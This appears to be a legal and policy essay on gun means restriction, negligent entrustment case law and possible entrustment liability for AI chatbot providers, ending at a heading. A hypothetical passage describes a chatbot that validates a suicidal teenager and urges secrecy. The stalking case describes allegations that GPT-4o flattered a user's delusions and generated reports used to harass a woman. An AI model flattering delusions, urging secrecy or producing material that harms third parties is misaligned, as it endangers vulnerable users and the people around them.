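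Teenagers often know where the key is too. Hastings, Carter and colleagues (2025) surveyed 487 pairs of parents and teenagers for *Parental Firearm Storage and Their Teens' Perceived Firearm Access in US Households*. Where the parent reported keeping every gun locked and unloaded, 36% of the teenagers still said they could get one and load it. Storage only weakly predicted reported access overall, and the factor that mattered most was whether the home had any unlocked gun. A second or third unlocked gun made no measurable difference, so a parent who locks four guns out of five may achieve very little.

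Locks probably do more against accidents than against suicide. According to *Firearm injury and young children*, 99% of accidental gun deaths at ages 0 to 5 involved a gun stored loaded and unlocked. *Firearm Deaths among Youth in the United States, 2007–2016* found that the odds of the gun having come from locked storage were about four times as high in youth suicides as in accidents. Unlike a toddler, a 16-year-old may be able to open a gun safe after watching a parent do it.

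### What happens when the gun is out of reach

Guns are unusually lethal, so taking one away can save a life even if the person still attempts suicide. *Carrying Firearms and Suicide Risk Among Adolescents* puts the fatality rate above 90% for attempts with a gun and below 3% for drug overdoses. Across all methods, 8.5% of suicidal acts in the United States between 2007 and 2014 were fatal, according to Medical Xpress' *Overall, 8.5 percent of suicide acts in U.S. are fatal* (2019). Even a short delay may outlast the impulse, because most people who make an attempt do so within an hour of first thinking about it.

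Most survivors of self-harm do not go on to die by suicide, at least in the following year. *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition* (Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell, 2014) pooled studies of people treated for self-harm and found that 1.6% died by suicide within 12 months. *Risk of subsequent self-harm, suicide attempts and suicide* put the figure at 0.26% among young people, although 17% harmed themselves again within the year. These studies cover self-harm of every kind, including acts the person did not expect to be fatal, and teenagers who reached for a gun may be at higher risk. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that somebody kept from one method will simply die by another.

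Australia shows what means restriction can do to a national death rate. *Declines in the Lethality of Suicide Attempts* (Spittal et al., 2012) counted 16,797 non-fatal attempts in 1994 and 32,304 in 2007, yet deaths fell from 2,287 to 1,787. The fatal share of all suicidal acts fell from 12.0% to 5.2%. Better recording of non-fatal attempts could explain part of that drop, but it can't explain why fewer people died. Deaths equal the number of attempts multiplied by the share that are fatal, and means restriction works by lowering that share.

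### Coal gas and pesticides

The best-known success of means restriction came from a change in Britain's gas supply that was made for reasons unrelated to suicide. British homes used to cook with coal gas, which contains carbon monoxide, and until the 1960s gas poisoning was the country's leading method of suicide, according to *Suicide fatalities in the US compared to Canada*. Suppliers then switched to less poisonous gas. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, found that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while gas went from more than 40% of the deaths to almost none. There were about 2,300 fewer gas suicides a year but only about 2,000 fewer suicides overall. If nothing else changed, suicides by other methods replaced around 300 of the gas deaths, or 13%.

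Sri Lanka deliberately restricted access to a means of suicide by phasing out the most toxic farm pesticides. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe et al., 2017) examined the effect of restrictions introduced between 2008 and 2011. From 2011 to 2015, the rate of suicide by pesticide fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 people, while the rate by other methods rose from 9.9 to 10.1. On those figures, substitution offset about 5% of the fall in pesticide suicides.

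Other countries had more mixed results. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 earlier reviews covering 179 studies. Gas suicides fell in all 13 countries where researchers could calculate the change, but suicides by other methods rose by 24% to 66% in eight of them. Some of that rise may already have been under way, and the percentages have different bases, so the rise can't be compared directly with the fall in gas suicides. The evidence on pesticides is clearer. The better recent studies found that bans cut pesticide suicides by 28% to 61% and suicides overall by 7% to 45%, though suicides by hanging increased in India.

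People seem to switch more easily the closer the alternative is. One review that Steeg and colleagues cover found that barriers at bridges and cliffs cut suicides there by 86%, but suicides at nearby sites rose by 44%. The barriers prevented more deaths than they displaced, even though another bridge is about as close a substitute as one can find.

The pesticide research also covers a direct counterpart to the gun safe, with discouraging results. Steeg and colleagues found five studies of community efforts to reduce access to pesticides without banning them, but only one was large enough to be informative. That trial gave farming households in rural Sri Lanka lockable containers and found no evidence that the containers reduced self-poisoning. The bans and the change of gas supply worked without households having to do anything, whereas a lockbox or gun safe helps only if the household uses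 it every day and the person at risk can't open it. Steeg and colleagues describe the studies of firearm restrictions in general as weak and the effects as small.

### A formula for averted harm

A simple model puts these steps together:

share of harm averted = a × c × b × (1 − r)

Here a is the share of the harm done through the gated source, and c is the share of suppliers who comply. b is the share of attempts that the gate stops, and r is the share of those stopped who reach the same harm another way. The table applies the formula to youth gun suicide under a storage law and to a hosted AI model whose users could turn to an open-weight rival. The numbers are illustrative, and those for the AI model are guesses.

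| | Guns at home | Hosted AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that runs through the gated source (a) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Suppliers who comply (c) | 0.2 | 1 |
| Attempts that the gate stops (b) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| People stopped who find no other route (1 − r) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Share of harm averted | 9% | 4% |

The gun values have some support. The gun comes from the home in 84% of youth suicides, according to *Firearm Safety Screening in the Pediatric Hospital Setting*, and 0.7 is close to what Grossman and colleagues found for locks. The value of r depends on how many people try another method and how lethal that method is. If half of the teenagers who can't reach a gun try another method, and that method kills 30% of the time compared with 90% for a gun, then r is 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.17. Even when substitution is common, it may cancel only a small part of the benefit.

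The compliance figure has the weakest support. *Association of Increased Safe Household Firearm Storage With Firearm Suicide* (Monuteaux et al., 2019) simulated a programme that had a 20% chance of persuading each gun-owning household with children to lock everything. In the simulation, youth deaths from gun suicide and accidents fell by about 10%. Because it counted only gun deaths, the comparable estimate here leaves out r, and the other three factors multiply to 11%. The close match supports the arithmetic, but nobody has shown that a law persuades anything like 20% of owners.

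Run backwards, the formula implies that about 23% of owners would have to start locking their guns because of a CAP law for it to cut youth gun suicides by 13%, the usual published estimate. A 5% cut, the bias-corrected estimate, would require only about 9%. The smaller estimate is easier to believe because surveys can barely detect any effect of the laws on storage. Even that may be optimistic, because the formula assumes that the owners who comply have children at average risk. If the first to comply are careful parents whose children are already at lower risk, the law would prevent fewer suicides than the formula predicts.

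Compliance is easier to achieve for a hosted AI model than for guns, because a deployer can change the rules for every account in an afternoon without persuading millions of households. If gun owners complied as fully, the same formula would give 45% instead of 9%. The difficulty for AI is r. A gun is a physical object, and a teenager who can't get one at home may have no quick way to find another. But a user whose request is refused can ask a different service, search the web or download an open-weight model, and a copy of the information is as good as the original.

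Making the same help harder to find elsewhere can therefore avert more harm than improving the filter. If the deployer in the table improves its filter to stop 90% of harmful requests instead of 50%, the share of harm averted rises from 4% to 7%. If the filter stays the same but only half of the people it stops can find the same help elsewhere, the share rises from 4% to 20%. One company can't do much about r alone, since it depends on what competitors allow and how capable the open-weight models are. Similarly, locking up one gun does little if another in the household is left unlocked.

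The value of 0.1 suits a fact that is already on many websites, but it is too pessimistic where the model contributes hours of troubleshooting that weaker models can't match, or where the user lacks the skill to run a model at home. How long the intention lasts also matters. Someone planning a computer intrusion over several weeks can spend a day finding another tool. For a person in a crisis that may pass within the hour, a refusal could work much as a locked drawer does, even if the same information is a few searches away. The same gate may therefore have a high r for the first person and a fairly low one for the second.

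### When the harm is in the conversation

The formula treats the chatbot as a means, like a gun or a bottle of pesticide. This fits best when the model does the harm itself, such as by breaking into a computer network on a user's instructions. It also fits reasonably well when the model supplies knowledge the user lacks. It fits suicide less well, because the means is still a physical object, and a parent who locks up the gun protects a child no matter what the child has read.

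Suppose a 15-year-old talks to a chatbot every night for two months. He asks once about suicide methods, and it refuses to answer. The rest of the time he tells it that his family would be better off without him, and it agrees that they don't understand him and encourages him to keep the conversations secret. If he then kills himself, the refusal will have withheld the information as intended but not prevented his death. His parents would say that the conversations deepened his wish to die, or kept him from telling anyone who could have helped.

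Means restriction cannot prevent that, because by definition it does not change the wish. In terms of the Australian figures, it lowers the share of attempts that are fatal, whereas a harmful conversation could increase the number of attempts. A filter for dangerous information can score well on every test of what it blocks and still have no effect on this kind of harm. Addressing that harm would require changing how the model responds over weeks, having a person step in, or ending the conversations.

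Substitution also works differently here. Instructions are interchangeable, but a teenager who is attached to one chatbot, with its memory of everything he has told it, may not find another an adequate replacement. So r could be much lower for a relationship than for a fact, and cutting off access could do more good than the 4% in the table suggests. It could also do harm, because locking up a gun doesn't remove a source of help, whereas a chatbot might be the only place where a lonely teenager admits to thinking about suicide. A deployer that closes his account ends any benefit of the conversations along with any harm, and the formula doesn't count the lost benefit.

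## Negligent entrustment: what a plaintiff must prove

Unlike a storage law, negligent entrustment depends on what the supplier knew, or had reason to know, about the person who received the thing.

Most courts take the rule from the Restatements of Torts, published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. The Second Restatement (1965) has two relevant sections and the Third (2010) has one.

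| Rule | What the defendant did | What the defendant knew | Who was hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Restatement, section 308 | Let someone use a thing, or carry on an activity, under the defendant's control | Knew or should have known that the person meant to create an unreasonable risk, or was likely to | Others |
| Second Restatement, section 390 | Supplied a chattel (a movable thing), directly or through somebody else | Knew or had reason to know that the person was likely to use it dangerously, because of "youth, inexperience, or otherwise" | The recipient, or others the supplier should have expected to be in danger |
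| Third Restatement, section 19 | Acted in a way that "foreseeably combines with or permits" misconduct | Could have foreseen the misconduct | Anyone, and the misconduct may be the plaintiff's own |

Courts usually apply Section 390. Section 19 doesn't mention entrustment, but its official comment gives the example of a defendant who makes available the instrument that a third party uses to do harm.

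Lawyers disagree about whether negligent entrustment differs from ordinary negligence. Engstrom, Lahav and colleagues (2017), in *Soto Amicus Brief*, thought it did not. The thirteen professors, one of whom helped draft the Third Restatement, asked only whether the defendant took adequate precautions given the foreseeable risk. The court they addressed, the Supreme Court of Connecticut, set a stricter test in *Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms International, LLC* (2019). A plaintiff must show that the defendant entrusted a potentially dangerous thing to someone, that the defendant knew or should have known this person was likely to use it dangerously, and that the dangerous use caused harm. A judge can therefore dismiss a complaint that gives no facts about the person who received the thing, whereas under the professors' approach most cases would go to a jury to weigh risks against precautions.

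### Supplying the thing

A supplier can be liable for negligent entrustment without handing the item to anyone. In a 1920 Colorado case, an eight-year-old shot someone with a rifle, and the court held the father liable because he had done nothing to keep the gun away from the children in the house. Viorst (2018), in *Negligent Entrustment of Guns and Other Dangerous Instrumentalities*, concludes from this and later decisions that Colorado courts would probably treat leaving a gun where a child can find it as a form of entrustment. Everytown Law cites an Ohio court that said this explicitly. On this reading, negligent entrustment overlaps with child-access prevention laws, although the plaintiff still has to show that the owner had reason to expect an unfit person to find the gun.

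The supplier also does not have to own the thing. A Florida court upheld a verdict against a bystander who handed a man's gun to him during a fistfight. But Viorst describes a Colorado couple who stored their adult son's rifle and returned it when he asked. They were not liable, because they had no right to keep it from him. Colorado courts have held that lending an unfit person money for a car does not count as supplying the car, but that giving the money might.

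Courts disagree about whether a plaintiff can bring an entrustment claim over a stolen gun. A Missouri appeals court rejected a claim over a gun that a robber took at knifepoint. The Washington Supreme Court sent a claim to a jury even though a visibly drunk customer had stolen the gun from a shop, because the plaintiff alleged that the shop had poor security.

Cases with middlemen are harder, because section 390 covers supply "through a third person" without saying how many people can come between the supplier and the user. In a New York case that Engstrom and colleagues cite, a man let his son use two all-terrain vehicles, and the son lent one to a 16-year-old friend, who crashed it and injured a passenger. The father wasn't there and didn't know who would be riding. The court upheld the verdict against him because he could have foreseen that his son would ride one vehicle and lend the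 other to a friend.

*Soto* shows a limit to this reasoning. In March 2010 a Connecticut woman bought a semi-automatic rifle. In December 2012 her son used it to kill 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School. The families sued the manufacturer, the distributor and the shop. They argued that the companies could foresee that some buyers would share such rifles with their sons and that a few of those sons would commit massacres, though they did not claim that anyone had reason to think the mother herself would misuse the rifle. The Supreme Court of Connecticut declined to extend the tort that far. It left open whether a shop would be liable if it knew that the buyer would pass the gun to a specific dangerous person, as when a parent buys a gun for a child standing at the counter.

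### Sales and loans

Some courts have based a legal rule on the difference in ordinary English between entrusting a car to a friend and selling one to a customer.

The trial judge in *Delana*, the Missouri case about the mother who phoned the gun shop, ruled that the state did not recognise negligent entrustment by a seller. In earlier appeals about cars, Missouri courts had reasoned that a seller gives up the vehicle for good and so entrusts nothing. The Supreme Court of Missouri rejected those decisions, noting that the official comment to section 390 lists sellers alongside lessors, donors and lenders. In older cases, including one from 1920 about fireworks sold to two young children, Missouri courts had also accepted that a seller could be liable for a dangerous sale, though they called it negligence rather than negligent entrustment. Most states that have considered the question agree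 with Missouri.

The Texas Supreme Court refused to adopt section 390 in *In re Academy* (2021). Survivors and relatives of people shot at a church in Sutherland Springs had sued the shop that sold the rifle, and the court ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. Justice Boyd's concurring opinion traces the Texas rule to a 1956 decision about a car. Texas holds an owner liable for what a borrower does because an owner has the right to control how the thing is used, a right that a seller has given up. A lower Texas court once conceded that the 1956 decision had relied on a version of section 390 that was later changed, but it still considered itself bound by the decision.

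The Missouri view seems better reasoned. A seller has complete control until the sale, and in *Delana* that was when the warning mattered. A shop that can't get the gun back has more reason to be careful before selling it. The best argument for the Texas rule is that a shop serves thousands of strangers, while someone who lends a car usually knows the borrower. But the knowledge requirement already protects a shop that knows nothing about its customer. The Texas rule also gives no protection to a supplier that keeps control, such as a car-rental firm or, perhaps, a company that runs an AI model for its users.

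### Learning of the danger later

Suppose a man lends his neighbour a hunting rifle in September, when he has no reason to worry. In November the neighbour's wife tells him that her husband has been threatening people. Does the lender have to ask for the rifle back?

None of the five leading cases answers this, because all five involved sales. The wording of the two older Restatement sections supports different answers. Section 390 covers someone who "supplies" a thing, which suggests a single moment in September. Section 308 covers someone who "permits" its use while it is under his control, and a lender who could demand the rifle back is arguably still permitting its use in November. Section 321, also in the Second Restatement, helps the plaintiff more. It requires a person who discovers that an earlier act has created an unreasonable risk to take reasonable care to prevent the harm, even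 if the act seemed safe at the time. How far this applies to goods already sold is disputed.

In *Casebolt v. Cowan* (1992), the Colorado Supreme Court considered the death of a man who was driving his employer's vehicle drunk. Viorst explains that the plaintiff had to show only that the employer controlled the vehicle when handing it over, not that it could still control the vehicle at the time of the crash. A supplier who knew of the danger at the start therefore can't escape liability on the ground that it had lost control by the time of the accident. The decision doesn't settle what a supplier must do if it learns of the danger only later.

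A Texas case shows that the passage of time can also help the supplier. *Texas Supreme Court Revisits Proximate Cause in Negligent Entrustment Case* (Robberson 2017) describes a customer who had his newly bought car towed to the dealer after it broke down, drank a six-pack of beer and left with a loaner car. Eighteen days later he caused a drunk-driving accident in it. The court held that the dealer was not liable because, even if the customer was too drunk to drive when he collected the car, he had since sobered up, and the accident resulted from later drinking.

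### Who counts as unfit

The official comment to section 390 lists several ways a person can be unfit. Someone may belong to a class "notoriously incompetent" to use the thing safely, may lack the necessary training, or may have misused such things before. A capable person is also unfit if he has "a propensity or fixed purpose" to misuse it, so the tort covers giving a gun to a skilled marksman who intends to kill as well as giving one to a toddler.

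The difficult question is when a person's membership in a group is enough to make supplying them negligent. In *Moning*, an 11-year-old bought two slingshots and gave one to his 12-year-old friend. A pellet from the buyer's slingshot ricocheted and blinded the friend in one eye. The friend sued the shop, the wholesaler and the manufacturer, claiming that it was negligent to market slingshots directly to children. He did not allege that any of them knew anything about the buyer.

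The Michigan Supreme Court split three to two in his favour. In *Moning v. Alfono*, Levin (1977) reasoned for the majority that a supplier must bear in mind how children behave. Even a child who understands a slingshot may fire it recklessly out of high spirits or bravado, and an expert put the speed of the pellets at over 350 miles an hour. The companies could instead have sold slingshots only to adults, so that a parent who knew the child could decide whether he was mature enough to have one. Some states and many cities already banned sales to minors.

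The court held only that reasonable people could disagree about whether selling slingshots to children is negligent, so a jury should decide, and it sent the case back for a new trial. Levin accepted that a judge could refuse to put bicycles and baseball bats to the same test, because society plainly accepts the injuries they cause. Justice Fitzgerald, dissenting, argued that section 390 was meant for suppliers who know something about an individual child, and that the majority was doing the legislature's job.

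Michigan lawyers still dispute how broadly *Moning* applies. A trial judge relied on it in a 2024 gun case. The seller being sued, JSD (2024), asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that *Moning* covers only products marketed directly to children.

The Connecticut court accepted that a class of people can be unfit, but only within narrow limits. It said that a person could be negligent for lending a car to a young child or a blind person without knowing anything else about them, and that a jury might reasonably say the same about guns. But the Sandy Hook families argued that a tiny fraction of young men commit atrocities, not that young men in general are incapable of using a rifle safely. The court thought accepting this argument would make every sale of such a rifle to a civilian negligent.

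The two cases suggest a rough test. A class is unfit if its defining trait makes misuse likely in an ordinary member. Immaturity makes most 11-year-olds careless with a slingshot, while being a young man only very slightly raises the chance that someone will carry out a school shooting. To identify the few dangerous members of a class like the second, a supplier needs information about individuals.

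### What the supplier knew

The Missouri gun shop had more information than most defendants have. Janet Delana gave the manager her daughter's full name, birth date and social security number. She told him that her daughter was severely mentally ill, had bought a gun from the same shop a month earlier and had tried to kill herself. She predicted that her daughter would come back after her next disability payment arrived. The manager recognised the daughter and noticed that she seemed nervous and in a hurry. But the shop's owner had taught his staff never to refuse a customer who passed the background check. The manager sold her a gun, and she shot her father within an hour of leaving the shop.

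In *Kitchen v. K-Mart Corporation* (1997), nobody had warned the shop, so the plaintiff relied on what the clerk could see. Thomas Knapp had drunk a fifth of whiskey and a case of beer before he went to buy a rifle. His handwriting was too poor to complete the federal form, so the clerk filled it in and had him initial the answers. Knapp then shot his ex-girlfriend, Deborah Kitchen, and left her quadriplegic. The clerk testified that Knapp had not seemed drunk, but experts testified that anyone who had consumed that much would have been visibly drunk, and a jury found K-Mart liable. The Supreme Court of Florida held that a shop can be liable for selling a gun to a buyer it knows is drunk. The ruling did not restore the verdict, because a lower court had separately ordered a new trial over a jury instruction about K-Mart's own policy against selling guns to intoxicated people.

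Both shops had followed the usual legal procedure for a sale, but that was no defence, because following a statute doesn't excuse a supplier who has reason to take further precautions.

Viorst explains that the two phrases in the Restatement set different standards. A person who "should know" something must make reasonable efforts to find it out, while a person with "reason to know" need only draw the obvious conclusions from the facts already available. Under the second standard, the K-Mart clerk had to consider why Knapp, a grown man, couldn't write legibly, but didn't have to ask him what he had been drinking. Colorado courts generally apply "reason to know", so a car dealer there doesn't have to look into a buyer's driving history.

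These standards may be hard to keep apart in practice. In an earlier case about a car dealer, the Florida court doubted that judges could limit liability to what a seller happens to notice during a normal sale. Once a jury has seen the injured plaintiff, it is easy to argue that the clerk ought to have looked harder. A rule that punishes suppliers only for what they notice also gives shops a reason not to train staff to look for warning signs, because plaintiffs can use what the staff notice. In a Kentucky case from 2025, the plaintiffs alleged that a gun buyer had behaved so strangely that another customer considered calling the police. They also alleged that gun shops train their staff to recognise such signs, and the judge let the claim go ahead.

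It is less clear whether a supplier counts as knowing information that it holds but nobody has read. Suppose Janet Delana had emailed the shop, and the manager hadn't opened the message before her daughter came in. The shop would have had every fact it needed without anyone there knowing them. *Delana* and *Kitchen* don't settle whether this is "reason to know", because in both cases an employee dealt with the buyer in person. The question matters much more for a company whose computers store millions of conversations that no employee has seen.

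### When the recipient commits a crime

Defendants in these cases usually argue that somebody else did the shooting. A deliberate crime can be a superseding cause, meaning a later event that relieves the defendant of responsibility, but it normally isn't one if it was a foreseeable result of the defendant's carelessness. Levin explained in *Moning* that defendants can't escape liability on the ground that a harm occurred when the risk of that harm is what made their conduct careless.

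The outcome therefore depends on what the supplier could foresee. Viorst contrasts two Colorado cases. In one, private sellers knew that the buyers of a shotgun were minors and showed them how to saw off the barrel. A federal court held that the sale could be a legal cause of the shooting spree that followed. In the other, a gas station sold a customer a cup of gasoline, which he threw over someone and set alight. The station was not liable, because nothing about the sale made that crime foreseeable.

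How closely the seller dealt with the buyer can also matter. Michigan's Supreme Court rejected a claim against a shop whose customer had taken ammunition from a self-service shelf and later shot someone. The Florida court distinguished that case from *Kitchen*, where the clerk had to fetch the rifle and help the buyer with his paperwork.

The defendant can also argue that the buyer would have got the item elsewhere. This substitution objection matters legally because a careless sale causes an injury only if the injury would not have happened without the sale. The argument is weak when a shooting follows within the hour, as in *Delana*, but would be stronger if the buyer had weeks to plan and several other shops nearby.

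### When the recipient commits suicide

Suicide cases are harder for plaintiffs because the traditional rule treats suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the causal chain between someone else's carelessness and the death. Courts developed two main exceptions. One applies when the defendant's wrongdoing caused a mental disturbance that left the person unable to understand the act or resist the impulse. The other applies when the defendant had a special duty to look after the person, as a jail or psychiatric hospital does. Many courts now ask more generally whether the suicide was foreseeable.

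Negligent entrustment fits the traditional rule badly, because section 390 expressly covers harm that recipients do to themselves. In *Casebolt*, Colorado's Supreme Court relied on this wording when it allowed the drunk driver's estate to sue his employer. If a shop sells a gun to a woman it knows to be suicidal, the sale is careless because she might kill herself, so it would be odd to excuse the shop because she did.

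To be liable, the supplier must still have had some reason to expect the harm. In *Rains v. Bend of the River* (2003), a Tennessee shop sold handgun ammunition to an 18-year-old who used it to kill himself. The appeals court accepted that selling ammunition could be negligent entrustment, but ruled that the shop was not liable because it could not reasonably have foreseen the suicide.

The defendant may also argue that the dead person was at fault. Under the comments to section 390, people who know they can't use a thing safely, and use it anyway, usually can't recover for their own injuries. Viorst writes that in Colorado the claim fails as a matter of law if they realised they were unfit, and that otherwise a jury compares their fault with the supplier's. A defendant could argue that someone who buys a gun to kill himself knows he is unfit to have it. That argument is much weaker for someone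 as ill as Delana's daughter, who heard voices telling her to kill herself and, according to the state's evaluation, could not appreciate what she was doing. It is also weaker for a child, because courts judge children's carelessness by what can be expected at their age.

In *Delana*, the mother's warning described a suicide attempt, but the daughter then killed someone else. The court still let the claim proceed because the alleged risk was to "herself and others." A supplier who hears that someone is suicidal can't assume that only that person is in danger.

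The injury must be physical, no matter who is hurt. Viorst notes that this includes the emotional consequences of a physical injury, but section 390 does not cover someone who suffers only distress or financial loss.

### The federal shield for gun sellers

Plaintiffs in gun cases must also overcome the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 (PLCAA), which bars most suits against gun manufacturers and sellers over harm from the criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun. The bar is broad enough that the court in *Delana* dismissed the mother's ordinary negligence claim against the shop, even though it rested on the same phone call and sale as her negligent entrustment claim. PLCAA applied although her daughter had been found not guilty by reason of insanity, because the shooting was still a criminal act.

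Negligent entrustment is one of the exceptions. Under PLCAA, it occurs when a seller supplies a gun, ammunition or component for another person's use, the seller "knows, or reasonably should know" that this person is likely to use it in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of physical injury to themselves or others, and the person does use it that way. The definition closely follows section 390. "Reasonably should know" sounds more demanding of sellers than section 390's "reason to know", but most courts treat the two as equivalent.

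The Act does not create a right to sue, so the plaintiff also needs a claim under state law. Courts disagree about how the two requirements interact. The Texas Supreme Court used the state's definition of negligent entrustment to decide whether the federal exception applied, and concluded that PLCAA itself barred the claim. Boyd thought this was a mistake because Congress had supplied a definition and the plaintiffs' claim matched it. On Boyd's reading, PLCAA did not bar the claim, which failed only because Texas law didn't recognise it.

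Both routes led to dismissal in Texas, but the difference could decide a case elsewhere. Suppose a state doesn't allow negligent entrustment claims against sellers but does allow an ordinary negligence claim for selling a gun to someone obviously dangerous. That claim survives on the Missouri court's reading, which agrees with Boyd's, if its facts fit the federal definition of negligent entrustment, but on the Texas reading the plaintiff may lose because the state calls the claim ordinary negligence.

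The definition also covers only sellers, so an Illinois judge dismissed an entrustment claim against Smith & Wesson in 2025 because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that the manufacturer was a seller of the gun. It also requires that the person who receives the gun "use" it dangerously, which complicates claims involving straw buyers, who buy guns for other people. A federal court in Minnesota has twice held that passing a gun on is not using it. Everytown Law, which sues gun companies, argues that the court misread the Act, and other courts have let such claims proceed. In 2015 a jury awarded $5.7 million to two Milwaukee police officers who were shot with a gun from an obvious straw sale.

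States can limit suits against gun dealers more than Congress does. Colorado passed a law in 2000 that protected dealers even from entrustment claims, and repealed it in 2023. AI companies have no equivalent of PLCAA, so a plaintiff suing one doesn't have to fit the claim into a federal exception.

### Parents convicted of homicide

Prosecutors have recently convicted parents on similar facts. A criminal case requires a worse kind of carelessness, called gross or criminal negligence, but not proof that the parents wanted or expected anyone to die.

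James Crumbley bought his 15-year-old son a pistol four days before the 2021 shooting at Oxford High School in Michigan, and Jennifer Crumbley took the boy to a shooting range with it. The day before the shooting, a teacher saw him looking up ammunition on his phone. His mother texted him that she wasn't mad and that he had to learn not to get caught. The next morning, a teacher found that he had drawn a gun and a bleeding body on a worksheet and written a plea for help. The school called both parents in. They left him there and didn't mention the pistol, which was in his backpack. He killed four students that afternoon.

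The parents argued that their son's crime, not their conduct, had caused the deaths. The Michigan Court of Appeals rejected that argument in 2023 and allowed the case to go to trial, because a jury could find that the shooting was a foreseeable result of what they had done and failed to do. Separate juries convicted them in 2024, and both appealed after the judge sentenced each to 10 to 15 years in prison.

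Colin Gray got his warning much earlier, in May 2023, when sheriff's officers in Georgia questioned him and his 13-year-old son about online threats to shoot up a school. The son denied making them. That Christmas, Gray gave him a semi-automatic rifle. In September 2024 the boy used it to kill two students and two teachers at Apalachee High School. A jury convicted Gray in 2026 of second-degree murder and involuntary manslaughter. In Georgia, second-degree murder includes causing a death through criminally negligent cruelty to a child, so prosecutors did not have to prove that Gray intended to kill.

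Gray's case closely resembles the tort, since he gave his son the rifle after a specific warning. The case against the Crumbleys depended more on what they did after buying the gun. When the school showed them the drawing, they still had authority over both their son and the pistol. They could have taken him home, searched his backpack or told the school that he had access to a gun. The civil cases leave it unclear whether a supplier must act on a warning that arrives after the supplier has handed over the item. But the Crumbleys still controlled the gun, and their failure to act on the warning was part of the evidence that sent them to prison.

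## Whether giving a user access to a model is entrustment

Like the Crumbleys, a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can withdraw access whenever it learns something alarming about the user, in its case by closing the account. In 2026, plaintiffs in California and Florida argued in court that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, committed negligent entrustment by failing to do so. No court appears to have decided whether the tort applies, so for now the arguments rest on the plaintiffs' allegations and on older cases about guns and cars.

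### The stalking case

A San Francisco woman using the pseudonym Jane Doe sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on April 9, 2026. The *Complaint*, written by her lawyer (Moghaddas, 2026), lists negligent entrustment first among six claims. Doe had not seen the user's chat logs when she sued, and she based her allegations on documents he had sent her and on his emails with OpenAI, which he had copied to her.

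The user is her ex-boyfriend, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur. After months of heavy use of GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, he came to believe he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. The chatbot's replies encouraged the belief, and he wrote to Doe that it scored him "a level 10 in sanity." After she left him, he used ChatGPT to produce dozens of reports about her, styled as psychological assessments. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. He sent the reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients.

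On August 28, 2025, OpenAI told him that it had found ongoing activity in the category "Mass Casualty Weapons" and was deactivating his account. Doe attributes the flag to an automated safety system. He appealed at once. Later that day OpenAI replied that it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding the decision and would not consider further appeals. The next day it wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access, apologised for the inconvenience and restored the account.

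His paid subscription did not come back with it, so he emailed OpenAI's Trust and Safety team to demand an explanation and compensation. One email linked to a ChatGPT report that he described as "AI scientific research" and that gave Doe's full name. The team answered on August 31 with advice on logging in to the right account. He wrote back that this was a matter of life or death and that he was writing 215 scientific papers, faster than he could read them. OpenAI restored the subscription.

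On November 13, Doe wrote to OpenAI. She gave the man's name and email address, called him her stalker, described the reports and said he had been using ChatGPT against her for seven months. She asked OpenAI to ban him permanently. Customer support replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that OpenAI was reviewing it, but she heard nothing more.

The harassment then turned into threats. On December 31 the man left a voicemail saying she was running out of time to avoid prison or keep her "legs intact." That day he also used ChatGPT to convert a message about her disappearance into Base64, which encodes data as plain characters, and sent it to her and her family. In January he texted her, "Who is going to kill you?" Police arrested him within two weeks, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.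 A court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental-health facility. On April 8 it ordered his release because the state had taken too long to transfer him there.

Two of Doe's claims bear on what OpenAI knew in August, but they have weaker support than the rest. She says a human member of the safety team reviewed the account and decided to restore it, but the email she quotes says only that "we" had determined the deactivation was a mistake. She also says the account contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation" when it was restored. Her evidence is a screenshot he sent around September 25, almost four weeks later, so it doesn't show what a reviewer would have seen.

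The second title may also be less sinister than it sounds. Law professor Eugene Volokh guesses in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* that it refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates the fetus. Doe's *Complaint* supports this reading, because its list of his "scientific papers" includes one on that subject. Nobody has offered an innocent explanation of the violence list.

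### The restraining order

When Doe's lawyers learned of the man's release, they asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that lasts until a judge can hold a fuller hearing. In *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), Moghaddas asked the court to make OpenAI do five things:

- block the man's access to all its products
- make sure he had not opened new accounts
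- tell Doe if he tried to log in
- warn the police and any other potential victims if it had reason to think him a threat
- preserve his chat logs and give them to Doe

OpenAI had offered to suspend his accounts and take some steps against new ones. Doe's side did not think that was enough, because OpenAI had suspended him once before and reversed the decision within a day.

On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on May 6 and to give the chat logs to Doe's lawyers by April 17, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI said it had suspended the account on April 8, when it was first informed of the situation. That date is hard to reconcile with Doe's email of the previous November, unless "the situation" means the man's release.

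We can learn little about entrustment from the order. A California judge deciding on such a request weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and strength on one can make up for weakness on the other. Keeping a suspended account suspended did OpenAI very little harm. Doe's lawyers also chose to argue ordinary negligence instead of entrustment at this stage, citing a California rule against exposing people to unreasonable risk from a third person's foreseeable conduct. The press does not seem to have reported what happened on May 6, or whether a judge has since ruled on the complaint.

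### The Florida State University suits

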